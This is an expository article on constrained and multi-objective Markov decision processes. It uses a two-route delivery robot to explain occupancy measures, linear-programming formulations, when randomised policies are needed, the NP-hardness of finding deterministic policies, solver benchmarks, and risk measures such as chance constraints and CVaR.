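# Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes: Safety Constraints in Planning with One Model and with Several

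## Markov decision processes, policies and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action. Operations researchers developed the theory from the 1950s for problems such as controlling stock and replacing machines. In *A Markovian decision process*, Bellman (1957) studied an equation that arose in S. E. Dreyfus's work on replacing industrial equipment.

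An ordinary MDP has a single reward to maximise. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a budget, which is an upper limit on an expected cost such as damage or fuel. A multi-objective MDP (MOMDP) gives each way of acting one value per objective and leaves the trade-off between objectives open. Both extensions can express a safety requirement, and both assume that the planner has a single correct description of the task. Planning is harder when there are several possible descriptions and nobody knows which is correct. All of these problems build on the ordinary MDP, and most of the reasoning about them uses the occupancy measure, which counts how often a decision maker takes each action in each state.

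### The model, and a robot with two routes

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, pictured the decision maker looking at the system once a day. Written out in full, an MDP consists of:

- a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state;
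- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1;
- a starting distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the process begins in $s$.

A complete description of this kind is called a *model* of the task. The process is "Markov" because its transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward $t$ days ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward today. Economists interpret this as impatience or interest. Discounting can also represent a process that has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping for good after each day, with rewards counting in full until it stops. At $\gamma = 0.9$, such a process lasts ten days on average. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) traces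 this second interpretation through the earlier literature.

Most of what follows uses one small example. Each day a robot makes a delivery by one of two routes. The short route brings a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of damage on average. The long route brings a reward of 6 and causes no damage. The robot starts each day at the depot, so there is only one state. The discount factor is 0.9, so successive days have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which sum to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

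### Policies, return and value

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, sort policies by how much the rule may take into account. A *history-dependent* policy may use the whole record of past states and actions. A *Markov* policy may use the current state and the time step. A *stationary* policy uses the current state alone. Any of these can be *deterministic*, with one fixed action for each situation, or *randomised*, with an action drawn from a probability distribution. (Vocabulary differs between authors. Denardo and colleagues reserve the bare word "stationary" for deterministic rules, and the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* have "memoryless" for what is here "stationary".)

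The robot's policy is history-dependent if it takes the long route after two short ones in a row. Taking the short route for the first thirty days and the long route from then on is a Markov policy. Tossing a coin every morning to choose the route is a stationary randomised policy, and always taking the short route is a stationary deterministic one.

The *return* of one run is the discounted sum of the rewards in it. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return:

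$$V^\pi(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action on day $t$, the first state comes from $\mu$, and $\pi$ supplies the actions. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the infinite sum is finite.

Damage is not part of the robot's reward, but we can total it with the same discounted sum. "Always short" earns a reward of $10 \times 10 = 100$ and causes expected damage of $1 \times 10 = 10$. "Always long" earns $6 \times 10 = 60$ and causes no damage. Written as (reward, damage) pairs, the two pure policies are (100, 10) and (60, 0).

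### Why one fixed action per state is enough

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy at all can reach from state $s$. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \right\}$$

The best achievable value from $s$ is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted best value of wherever that action leads. Cesa-Bianchi (2025) states in *Discounted MDP* that $V^*$ is the only solution to this equation, and that a stationary policy that picks a maximising action in every state has value $V^*$. For the robot, the equation is $V^* = \max\{10 + 0.9V^*,\ 6 + 0.9V^*\}$, so $V^* = 100$ and the short route is optimal.

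An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. Suppose the process is in state $s$ on day 50. The transition probabilities and rewards are the same as on day 0, and the horizon is still infinite. Discounting has shrunk all later rewards by a common factor, which does not change their ranking. The decision maker therefore faces the same problem as someone starting in $s$ on day 0, and the same action is optimal for both, so knowing the date or the history does not help. Randomising does not help either, because a randomised choice earns a weighted average of what the individual actions would earn, and an average never exceeds its largest member.

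The argument assumes that there is no fixed last day. With one, day 50 differs from day 0 because less time remains, so a finite horizon calls for a deterministic policy that also depends on time (He and Cevher, 2023, *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*). The point about averages assumes a single number to maximise, which will no longer be the case once a budget is added.

The same policy is best from every starting state. *The Fundamental Theorem* treats this as somewhat surprising, which is reasonable, since a policy that is good from one state could easily have been poor from another.

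*Value iteration* approximates $V^*$ by starting from any guess and repeatedly putting the current guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get the next one. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. For the robot, a first guess of 0 leads to 10, then 19, then 27.1, and on towards 100. Comparing all deterministic stationary policies one by one quickly becomes impractical, because there are $|A|^{|S|}$ of them, which is over a million with two actions and twenty states. Methods that track state values take time only polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

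### The occupancy measure

Value iteration handles one reward. A more flexible tool comes from adding up the same quantities in a different order. For a policy $\pi$, a starting distribution and a set of transition probabilities, the *occupancy measure* is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

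Over all states and actions these numbers sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the total weight of the days, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. (Some authors multiply everything by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is 1. Nothing of substance changes.) The value of the policy is then a plain weighted sum:

$$V^\pi(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The definition of value adds up rewards day by day. With the occupancy measure, one first counts how often each pair of state and action occurs, discounting later occurrences, then multiplies each count by its reward and adds the results. As Denardo and colleagues point out, two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function. The counts do not depend on the rewards or penalties, so the same counts can be used to calculate both reward and damage. "Always short" has an occupancy of 10 on the short route and 0 on the long one,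 and multiplying these by each route's reward and damage gives the pair (100, 10).

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The counts have to fit the way the system moves, and the *balance equations* express this, one for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

The left side is the discounted visits to $s'$. A visit on day 0 happens with probability $\mu(s')$. Any later visit comes from some state and action on the day before, and it carries one more factor of $\gamma$ because it falls one day later. Discounted visits to a state therefore equal its starting probability plus the discounted inflow. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the same system the "Bellman flow equations".

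With a single depot, the robot's balance equation only repeats that the two counts sum to 10. A two-state process from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows the flow better. An agent in the left state can stay or move right, and once in the right state it stays there forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a start on the left, and a policy that stays left with probability one half, visits to the left state satisfy $x_L = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times x_L$, so $x_L$ is about 1.82. The right state gets the inflow from the left plus its own, so $x_R = 0.9 \times (0.5\, x_L + x_R)$, which makes $x_R$ about 8.18 and the sum of the two 10, as required.

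One can also go backwards, from counts to a policy. Divide the count of each action by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

In a state whose total is zero, any choice works, because the policy never reaches that state. Every non-negative solution of the balance equations is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy that this division produces. This holds because, once the action probabilities are fixed, the balance equations become a linear system in the state totals alone. When $\gamma$ is below 1, that system has exactly one solution, so the new policy's state totals must equal the original totals.

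Suppose the robot follows a history-dependent policy that alternates between the two routes, starting with the short one. Its discounted count is $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots$, about 5.26, for the short route and about 4.74 for the long one. Dividing each count by their sum gives a stationary policy that takes the short route with probability 0.526 every morning, and this policy has the same occupancy measure as the alternating one. The same construction works for any policy, so a planner who cares only about expected discounted sums needs to consider only stationary policies, provided randomised ones are allowed.

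The totals match, but the probabilities on each day do not. The alternating robot always takes the short route on the first day, while its stationary counterpart does so with a probability of about one half. Matching the probabilities of states and actions on each day requires a Markov policy, and Piunovskiy and Zhang cite an old result, the Derman–Strauch lemma, which guarantees that such a policy exists. The stationary copy also depends on the starting distribution. *The Fundamental Theorem* warns that there may be no single stationary policy that reproduces the values of a history-dependent one from every state. The counts also depend on the transition probabilities, so the same policy can have different occupancy measures in different models.

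### Planning as a linear program

A linear program is the problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Planning in one known model takes exactly this form once the unknowns are the counts $x(s,a)$:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

subject to the balance equation for every state and $x(s,a) \ge 0$ for every pair. Solve it, divide, and the result is an optimal policy. Cesa-Bianchi lists the total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a further constraint, but it already follows from adding the balance equations together.

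The problem is linear because its unknowns are the discounted visit counts rather than the policy's parameters. In the two-state process, if $p$ is the probability of staying in the left state, the discounted visits to that state are $1/(1-0.9p)$, which is nonlinear in $p$. With many states, these nonlinear terms multiply together, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the problem is not even convex when the policy's parameters are the unknowns.

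The set of admissible counts is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* indicate why. At a corner, a linear program has no more positive unknowns than equations, and here there is one equation per state. If the process can start in every state, each state has at least one action with a positive count, so each has exactly one. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner, which again shows that an ordinary MDP needs no randomisation.

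The Bellman equation is still present in the background. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with one unknown for each equation of the original. In this case the dual has one unknown $V(s)$ per state, and it minimises $\sum_s \mu(s)V(s)$ subject to

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every state and action. For the robot that means $V \ge 100$ from the short route and $V \ge 60$ from the long one, and the smallest number that satisfies both is 100, the value that the Bellman equation gave. Manne had connected the two subjects in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), with an inventory problem as his illustration. He thought the link worth knowing even if it should bring no gain in computation. *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* carried the combination over to discounted costs.

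For the two-route robot, the whole program is to maximise $10\,x(\text{short}) + 6\,x(\text{long})$, with the two counts non-negative and summing to 10. The solution is to take the short route every day, and the calculation does not include damage. A designer may know how much damage is tolerable but have no defensible rate for converting damage into reward, which is a good reason to limit damage separately. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* similarly says that problems like designing the software of a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. Expected damage is a weighted sum of the same counts, here $x(\text{short})$, so a limit on it adds one linear inequality to the program.

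## Constrained Markov decision processes: one reward and a budget for each cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs alongside its reward. Each cost $c_k(s,a)$, for $k = 1,\dots,K$, gives a number to every state and action, just as the reward does, and comes with a budget $d_k$. The planner looks for the policy with the highest value among those that keep every expected cost within its budget:

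$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r^\pi(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_k}^\pi(\mu) \le d_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here $V_r^\pi(\mu)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$, and $V_{c_k}^\pi(\mu)$ is the same sum for cost $k$. The search covers all policies, including history-dependent and randomised ones. Reward and costs share the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting distribution. A minimum requirement, such as a lower limit on completed deliveries, becomes a cost constraint when the planner reverses the sign of both the quantity and its limit.

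A policy that respects all the budgets is *feasible*, and some CMDPs have no feasible policy. If even the robot's long route caused half a unit of damage a day, total damage could never fall below 5, so no policy could meet a budget of 4. With a single budget, the planner can check in advance whether a feasible policy exists by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost. Several budgets must be checked together, because each may be achievable alone even when no policy meets them all.

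Derman and Klein worked on Markov decision problems with constraints in the 1960s, and Kallenberg developed linear-programming methods for them in the 1980s. *Linear programming formulation* refers readers to Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for a detailed treatment.

### The linear program

Expected costs, like expected reward, are weighted sums of the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$. A CMDP is therefore the linear program for an ordinary MDP with one more inequality for each budget:

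$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

$$\sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

$$x(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

The objective, the balance equations and the non-negativity conditions on the counts are the same as in an ordinary MDP, and so is the division that turns a solution into a policy. Only the third line is new, and it multiplies the counts by the costs and requires each total to stay within its budget. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ unknowns and $|S|+K$ constraints besides non-negativity, so each budget adds one constraint and no unknowns.

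Discounting avoids two problems with this construction, which Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) describe in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state may be infinite, and a solution of the linear program may not correspond to any policy.

Value iteration does not extend easily to constraints. In the Bellman equation, the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from that state onward. Under a budget, it may also depend on costs that the policy incurs in other runs. Saldi (2018) warns in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the dynamic programming principle does not hold in general under constraints.

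The two-state process from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates the difficulty. An agent in the left state can stay there or move right permanently. The discount factor is now 0, so only the first day counts. Moving right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A day in the right state has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Staying left has no reward or cost, and the budget is 0.

Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $q$ the probability of moving right from there. Expected cost is $\beta q - (1-\beta)$, so the budget requires $q \le (1-\beta)/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the agent should always move. If $\beta$ is 0.75, it should move with probability one third, and if $\beta$ is 1 it should never move. The best choice in the left state depends on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else, so the agent cannot determine it from its own future alone. Unlike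 an ordinary MDP, a CMDP does not in general have one policy that is best from every starting state.

Dynamic programming can be used again if the state also records the cost so far, but this cost is continuous, so the number of possible states becomes infinite. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider this effectively intractable for methods that store a value for each state. Linear programming has long been the main alternative. According to *The Linear Program approach in multi-chain Markov Decision Process revisited*, it was for a time the only approach to problems with several constraints.

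### The robot with a damage budget of 4

Suppose that the delivery robot may cause at most 4 units of expected discounted damage. Its linear program is

$$\max\ 10\,x(\text{short}) + 6\,x(\text{long})$$

$$x(\text{short}) + x(\text{long}) = 10, \qquad x(\text{short}) \le 4, \qquad x(\text{short}),\ x(\text{long}) \ge 0$$

Replacing $x(\text{long})$ by $10 - x(\text{short})$ turns the objective into $60 + 4\,x(\text{short})$. Each discounted use of the short route adds 4 to the value, so the robot should use it as much as the budget allows. The solution is $x(\text{short}) = 4$ and $x(\text{long}) = 6$, with a value of $40 + 36 = 76$. Dividing each count by their sum gives a policy that takes the short route with probability 0.4 every morning.

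There are only two deterministic stationary policies. "Always short" causes 10 units of damage, which exceeds the budget. "Always long" is feasible but earns only 60 and uses none of the budget. In an ordinary MDP, randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic policy. Here, the better of the two policies is infeasible, and randomising between them can satisfy the budget while earning more than "always long".

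For any damage budget $d$ between 0 and 10, the best value is $60 + 4d$. The slope, 4, is this problem's Lagrange multiplier, the value added by each extra unit of budget. The best deterministic stationary policy has a value of 60 at every budget below 10 and 100 at a budget of 10. With a budget of 9.9, the robot would lose 39.6 without randomising, nearly the whole difference between its best and worst policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that a loss of this size is possible in general.

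A policy with memory cannot improve on 76, because some randomised stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same reward and damage. The argument holds for any number of budgets, since the occupancy measure determines every cost. It requires randomised policies, however, and a robot restricted to deterministic rules can still gain from keeping track of time.

### How much randomisation a budget requires

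A CMDP with $K$ budgets always has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $K$ more actions, counted over all states, than a deterministic policy would. Such a policy therefore randomizes in at most $K$ states, however large the CMDP is. Denardo and colleagues attribute this result to Feinberg and Shwartz, who proved it even for countably many states.

For a finite problem, the bound comes from counting equations. Adding an unknown for the unspent part of each budget turns the budget inequalities into equations. The program then has $|S|$ balance equations and $K$ budget equations. As in an ordinary MDP, a feasible program has an optimal solution at a corner, with no more positive unknowns than equations, so at most $|S|+K$ of the counts are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive count, which leaves at most $K$ for extra actions. The bound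 still holds if the policy never visits some states, because their balance equations become $0 = 0$ and drop out.

With one budget and a million states, the planner can thus find an optimal policy that randomises between two actions in at most one state. With three budgets, the policy might randomise between two actions in each of three states, or among four actions in a single state. A budget that the policy does not use up allows no extra action, because the unused part is itself one of the positive unknowns.

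The same bound has a second form, in which the decision maker draws one deterministic stationary policy by lottery at the start and follows it forever, instead of tossing a coin each time it reaches a certain state. Denardo and colleagues show that a feasible problem with $K$ budgets has an optimal lottery over at most $K+1$ such policies. They also show how to order the policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. For the robot, the lottery picks "always short" with probability 0.4 and "always long" with probability 0.6, so the expected reward is $0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 60 = 76$ and the expected damage is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$.

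The number $K+1$ has a geometric explanation. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies, and each budget cuts this polytope with a hyperplane. One cut makes new corners only where it crosses an edge, and every point on an edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends. With $K$ cuts, a new corner lies on a face of at most $K$ dimensions, where every point is a mixture of at most $K+1$ of the original corners.

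The odds in the lottery usually differ from the odds of the daily coin. If the agent in the two-state process starts on the left and stays there with probability one half each day, then with a discount factor of 0.9, staying and moving each have a discounted count of $10/11$. A policy that always stays has a count of 10 for the left state, and a policy that moves at once has a count of 1. The formula of Denardo and colleagues computes each policy's weight by dividing its action's count under the daily coin by the policy's own count for the state. This gives $1/11$ for "always stay" and $10/11$ for "move at once". A single draw with these weights produces the same expected totals as a fair coin every day.

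Altman's later paper, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, gives a linear program that directly finds optimal mixtures of deterministic stationary policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that the $K+1$ bound also holds for certain undiscounted problems with non-negative costs and very general state spaces, where some policies have infinite occupancy measures.

### Deterministic stationary policies are hard to find

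If randomisation is forbidden, the problem is to find the best deterministic stationary policy that respects the budgets. For the robot this means comparing two policies, but the general problem is NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000 in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in time that grows at most polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

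The proof translates the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a CMDP. A Hamiltonian cycle follows the arrows of a graph, visits every node exactly once and returns to its starting node. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-complete. In the CMDP, each node is a state, and each outgoing arrow is an action that leads with certainty to the node it points to. Each departure from a chosen starting node counts as 1.

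A deterministic stationary policy on this graph traces a single path. If the path never comes back to the starting node, the discounted number of departures is 1. If it comes back every $m$ steps, the number is

$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}$$

The path cannot repeat any other node before it returns, because a deterministic stationary policy would then repeat that smaller loop forever. A return every $m$ steps therefore means a cycle through exactly $m$ different nodes. In a graph with $N$ nodes, the policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the count equals $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Two constraints can enforce this equality by bounding the count above and below by that number. A fast method for deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy satisfies both constraints would also quickly decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

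With five nodes and a discount factor of 0.9, the required count is about 2.44. A cycle through three nodes gives 3.69 and a path that never returns gives 1, so neither meets the requirement, but a randomised policy can meet it by combining them. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example on a five-node graph. At this discount factor, the example amounts to entering a three-node cycle from the starting node with probability 0.81, and otherwise leaving for a loop that never leads back. The count is again 2.44, although the policy does not follow a Hamiltonian cycle.

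This is why the randomised problem can be easy while the deterministic one is hard. Solving the linear program quickly gives counts that meet the constraints, but those counts may belong to a mixture of this sort. Eshragh and colleagues report that at every corner of the constrained polytope that is not a Hamiltonian cycle, the policy splits between two arrows at exactly one node. The second arrow is the one extra action that the counting argument allows when a single equation is added to the balance equations.

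NP-hardness describes the worst case, so exact methods may still solve particular problems. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* reduces the task to a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no unknown for each state and action can express the restriction to deterministic policies. Each state has at most one "yes", and the count is zero wherever the answer is "no". McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time*, presents an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required, under mild assumptions about the rewards.

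### Is randomised behaviour acceptable?

Deterministic policies have practical advantages despite the difficulty. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) mentions that stationary deterministic policies need little computation to run. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a more serious concern, that randomisation is often "too hard to sell". According to this blog post, if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the outcome, whether anyone can reproduce it, and how to explain it, and the same questions will arise for self-driving cars. The robot's operator might likewise struggle to explain to the owner of a damaged fence that the robot chose the short route at random, with probability 0.4.

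Pseudorandom numbers partly address the objection. A computer generates them from a stored starting value, so an investigator can replay the exact sequence of choices. According to the blog post, this helps with reproducibility but not with accountability or explanation.

A randomised stationary policy may keep randomising forever, but *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that in some optimal policies the number of constraints, $K$, limits the randomisation along any one run. According to Denardo and colleagues, these policies become stationary and deterministic after finitely many steps. Before that point, they use at most $K$ more actions, over all combinations of day and state, than a deterministic Markov policy.

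In the robot's version, the robot starts with a damage budget of 4 units, takes the short route and uses 1. The remaining 3 units become $3/0.9 \approx 3.33$ when measured from the next day, since damage on that day counts only 0.9 as much. After three more days on the short route, the budget falls to 2.59, then 1.77, then 0.855. This is too little to take the short route with certainty on the fifth day, so the robot takes it with probability 0.855 and takes the long route on every later day. Expected damage is exactly 4 and the value is exactly 76, and the robot randomises only on the fifth day. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves the general algorithm for finding such policies by studying how the optimal randomised policy changes with the budget.

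The robot can even do without the last toss. Suppose it takes the short route on the first four days and on the seventh, and the long route on all others. Damage is then $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.531 \approx 3.97$ and the value is about 75.88. This fixed timetable recovers almost all of the 16 units that a deterministic stationary policy loses, and adding suitable later days on the short route brings the value arbitrarily close to 76. The method works only when many days carry substantial weight. At a discount factor of 0, only the first day counts, and a timetable offers no more than the two pure policies.

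The lottery over policies is also easier to defend than a daily coin when there are many robots. A company with ten robots could permanently assign four to the short route and six to the long one. The average would meet the budget, and the company could publish and explain the assignment. Each robot on the short route would still cause 10 units of expected damage, so this helps only if the company cares about the average over its fleet.

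These replies answer the objection to randomness better than they answer one about fairness or predictability. A timetable that puts most of the damage early is fully reproducible, but people who live along the short route may like it no better than the coin flip. If the policy must use one fixed action per state, the robot has to accept a value of 60, and in a large problem the policy is also harder to find.

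### How large a problem a computer can solve

When randomised policies are acceptable and the model is known, the main computational obstacle is the size of the problem. Grontas and colleagues tested a solver for this setting on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The solver alternates between two easier tasks. It solves a modified MDP without the budgets, then moves the resulting counts to the nearest point that satisfies the budgets. If a feasible policy exists, the two sets of counts converge as these steps repeat.

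The test problems were random MDPs with 10 actions, 10 linear constraints and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to 5% of the states in the sparse problems and 50% in the dense ones. The table gives average times in seconds for the new method and for Gurobi, a commercial solver that solves the linear program directly.

| States | New method, sparse | Gurobi, sparse | New method, dense | Gurobi, dense |
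|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 2.96 |
| 3,000 | 11.52 | 20.13 | 4.98 | 118.15 |
| 5,000 | 11.89 | 71.98 | 10.58 | 756.65 |

A standard method that adjusts penalties for breaking the constraints took 86 to 88 seconds on the largest problems. The new method is faster but somewhat less accurate, with objective values typically 1% to 5% worse than Gurobi's. Its stopping rule also allows the solution to exceed each budget very slightly. Grontas and colleagues describe direct linear programming as computationally challenging even for small problems. Their figures support this for dense problems, but 72 seconds for 5,000 sparsely connected states seems workable for a plan computed only once.

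A problem with 5,000 states and 10 actions has 50,000 unknown counts and, in the dense case, about 125 million transition probabilities. By the counting argument, it has an optimal policy that is deterministic in at least 4,990 states. Still, 5,000 is a small number of states. Thirteen yes-or-no facts about a situation already produce 8,192 combinations, so a detailed description of a real task quickly produces too many states for solvers that list every one.

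Grontas and colleagues also studied budgets that no policy can meet. A simulated agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, with a 5% chance on each move of slipping to a random neighbouring cell. One budget limited collisions and the other limited the length of the journey. As the collision budget tightened, the agent took longer, safer paths. At the strictest setting, no policy could satisfy both budgets, and the solver returned a policy that came as close as possible.

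When journey length was also tightly limited, that policy appeared to choose at random between two strategies, neither of which a designer would want. One took the agent to its destination along a path that was not safe enough, and the other had it wander in an area without obstacles. The solver also computes the smallest change to the constraints that would make the problem feasible. This is probably more useful than the policy, because it lets the designer decide which budget to relax before the agent moves.

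## What a limit on expected cost guarantees, and what it does not

A CMDP budget limits the average cost over all the runs that a policy could produce. Suppose that one policy costs 1 unit in every run, while another costs nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 units in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a budget of 1 admits both, and if they also earn the same reward, the CMDP ranks them equally. They may be equally safe if 100 units represents a hundred small repairs, but not if it represents somebody's death.

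The budget does limit how often rare disasters can occur. If costs are never negative, a policy that respects a budget of $d$ costs $c$ or more in a run with probability at most $d/c$. This is Markov's inequality, and it holds because a higher probability would by itself push the average above $d$. With a budget of 1, a cost of 100 can occur in at most 1% of runs. The second policy reaches this bound exactly, so no stronger guarantee follows from the expectation alone.

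The linear program for a CMDP does not distinguish between such policies. Suppose the delivery robot causes exactly 1 unit of damage each time it takes the short route. The lottery that picks "always short" with probability 0.4 causes 10 units of damage in 40% of runs and none in the rest, while the fixed timetable causes about 3.97 units in every run. Their occupancy measures are almost the same because an occupancy measure does not record which costs fall in the same run. A planner who wants a stricter limit usually has to add this information to the state.

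### Stricter limits and what they cost to compute

Other measures do separate the two policies:

| Measure | 1 unit in every run | 100 units in one run out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of the worst run | 1 | 100 |

A designer can limit the expected cost, the probability of overspending or the worst-case cost. A limit on the probability of overspending, or *chance constraint*, requires $\Pr(C > d) \le \alpha$, where $C$ is the total cost of a run, $d$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates the difference between the three limits with a commuter. Driving has the lowest expected journey time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train gets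 the commuter to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.99. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Someone who wants the lowest average time should drive, someone who wants to arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days can take the train, and someone who must always arrive within 45 minutes has to cycle.

Minimising the expected journey time takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any policy can keep the total cost within a budget with a given probability is much harder. Haase and Kiefer (2014) prove in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* that this problem is EXP-complete when costs are whole numbers and the process ends at a target state, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. If the process can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which still makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

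The standard method adds the cost so far to the state and then maximises the probability of reaching the target before the cost passes the budget. This is an ordinary planning problem, but a larger one. With 5,000 states and a budget of 1,000 units, it has about 5 million combinations of state and cost. The running time is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that it grows with the budget and not with the number of digits needed to write it. The method may therefore be practical for a budget of 20 collisions, but it is much less likely to be practical for a budget of a million euros counted in cents.

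A chance constraint also ignores the size of a violation, so a run that exceeds the budget by 1 unit counts the same as one that exceeds it by 1,000. Once a run has exceeded the budget, the constraint does nothing to limit further cost in that run.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) closes this gap by averaging the worst outcomes. For a cost $C$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of worst runs, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

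The minimising $\nu$ is the threshold at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess over it. In the policy with a rare cost of 100, the worst 5% of runs begin at a cost of 0 and have an average excess of 20. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary expectation, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. A budget on CVaR also implies the two weaker limits, since the expected cost then stays within the budget and the probability of exceeding it is at most $\alpha$. (Names vary here too. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use "CVaR" for a limit on the expected excess over a fixed budget.)

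Mixing policies affects CVaR differently from expected cost. Over the worst half of runs, "always short" has an average damage of 10 and "always long" has 0. The lottery with weights 0.4 and 0.6 has an average of 8 rather than $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, because its worst half consists of the 40% of runs with damage of 10 and another 10% with none. The linear program relied on a mixture's cost being the weighted average of its policies' costs, which is not true of CVaR.

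How hard CVaR is to compute depends on how the payoff is defined. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives a polynomial-time method, based on linear programming, for a single payoff that is either a long-run average or depends only on which target state the process reaches first. With several such payoffs, the problem becomes NP-hard, partly because a combination of CVaR constraints can force a policy to be deterministic. For a cost that accumulates on the way to a goal, *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a pseudo-polynomial method.

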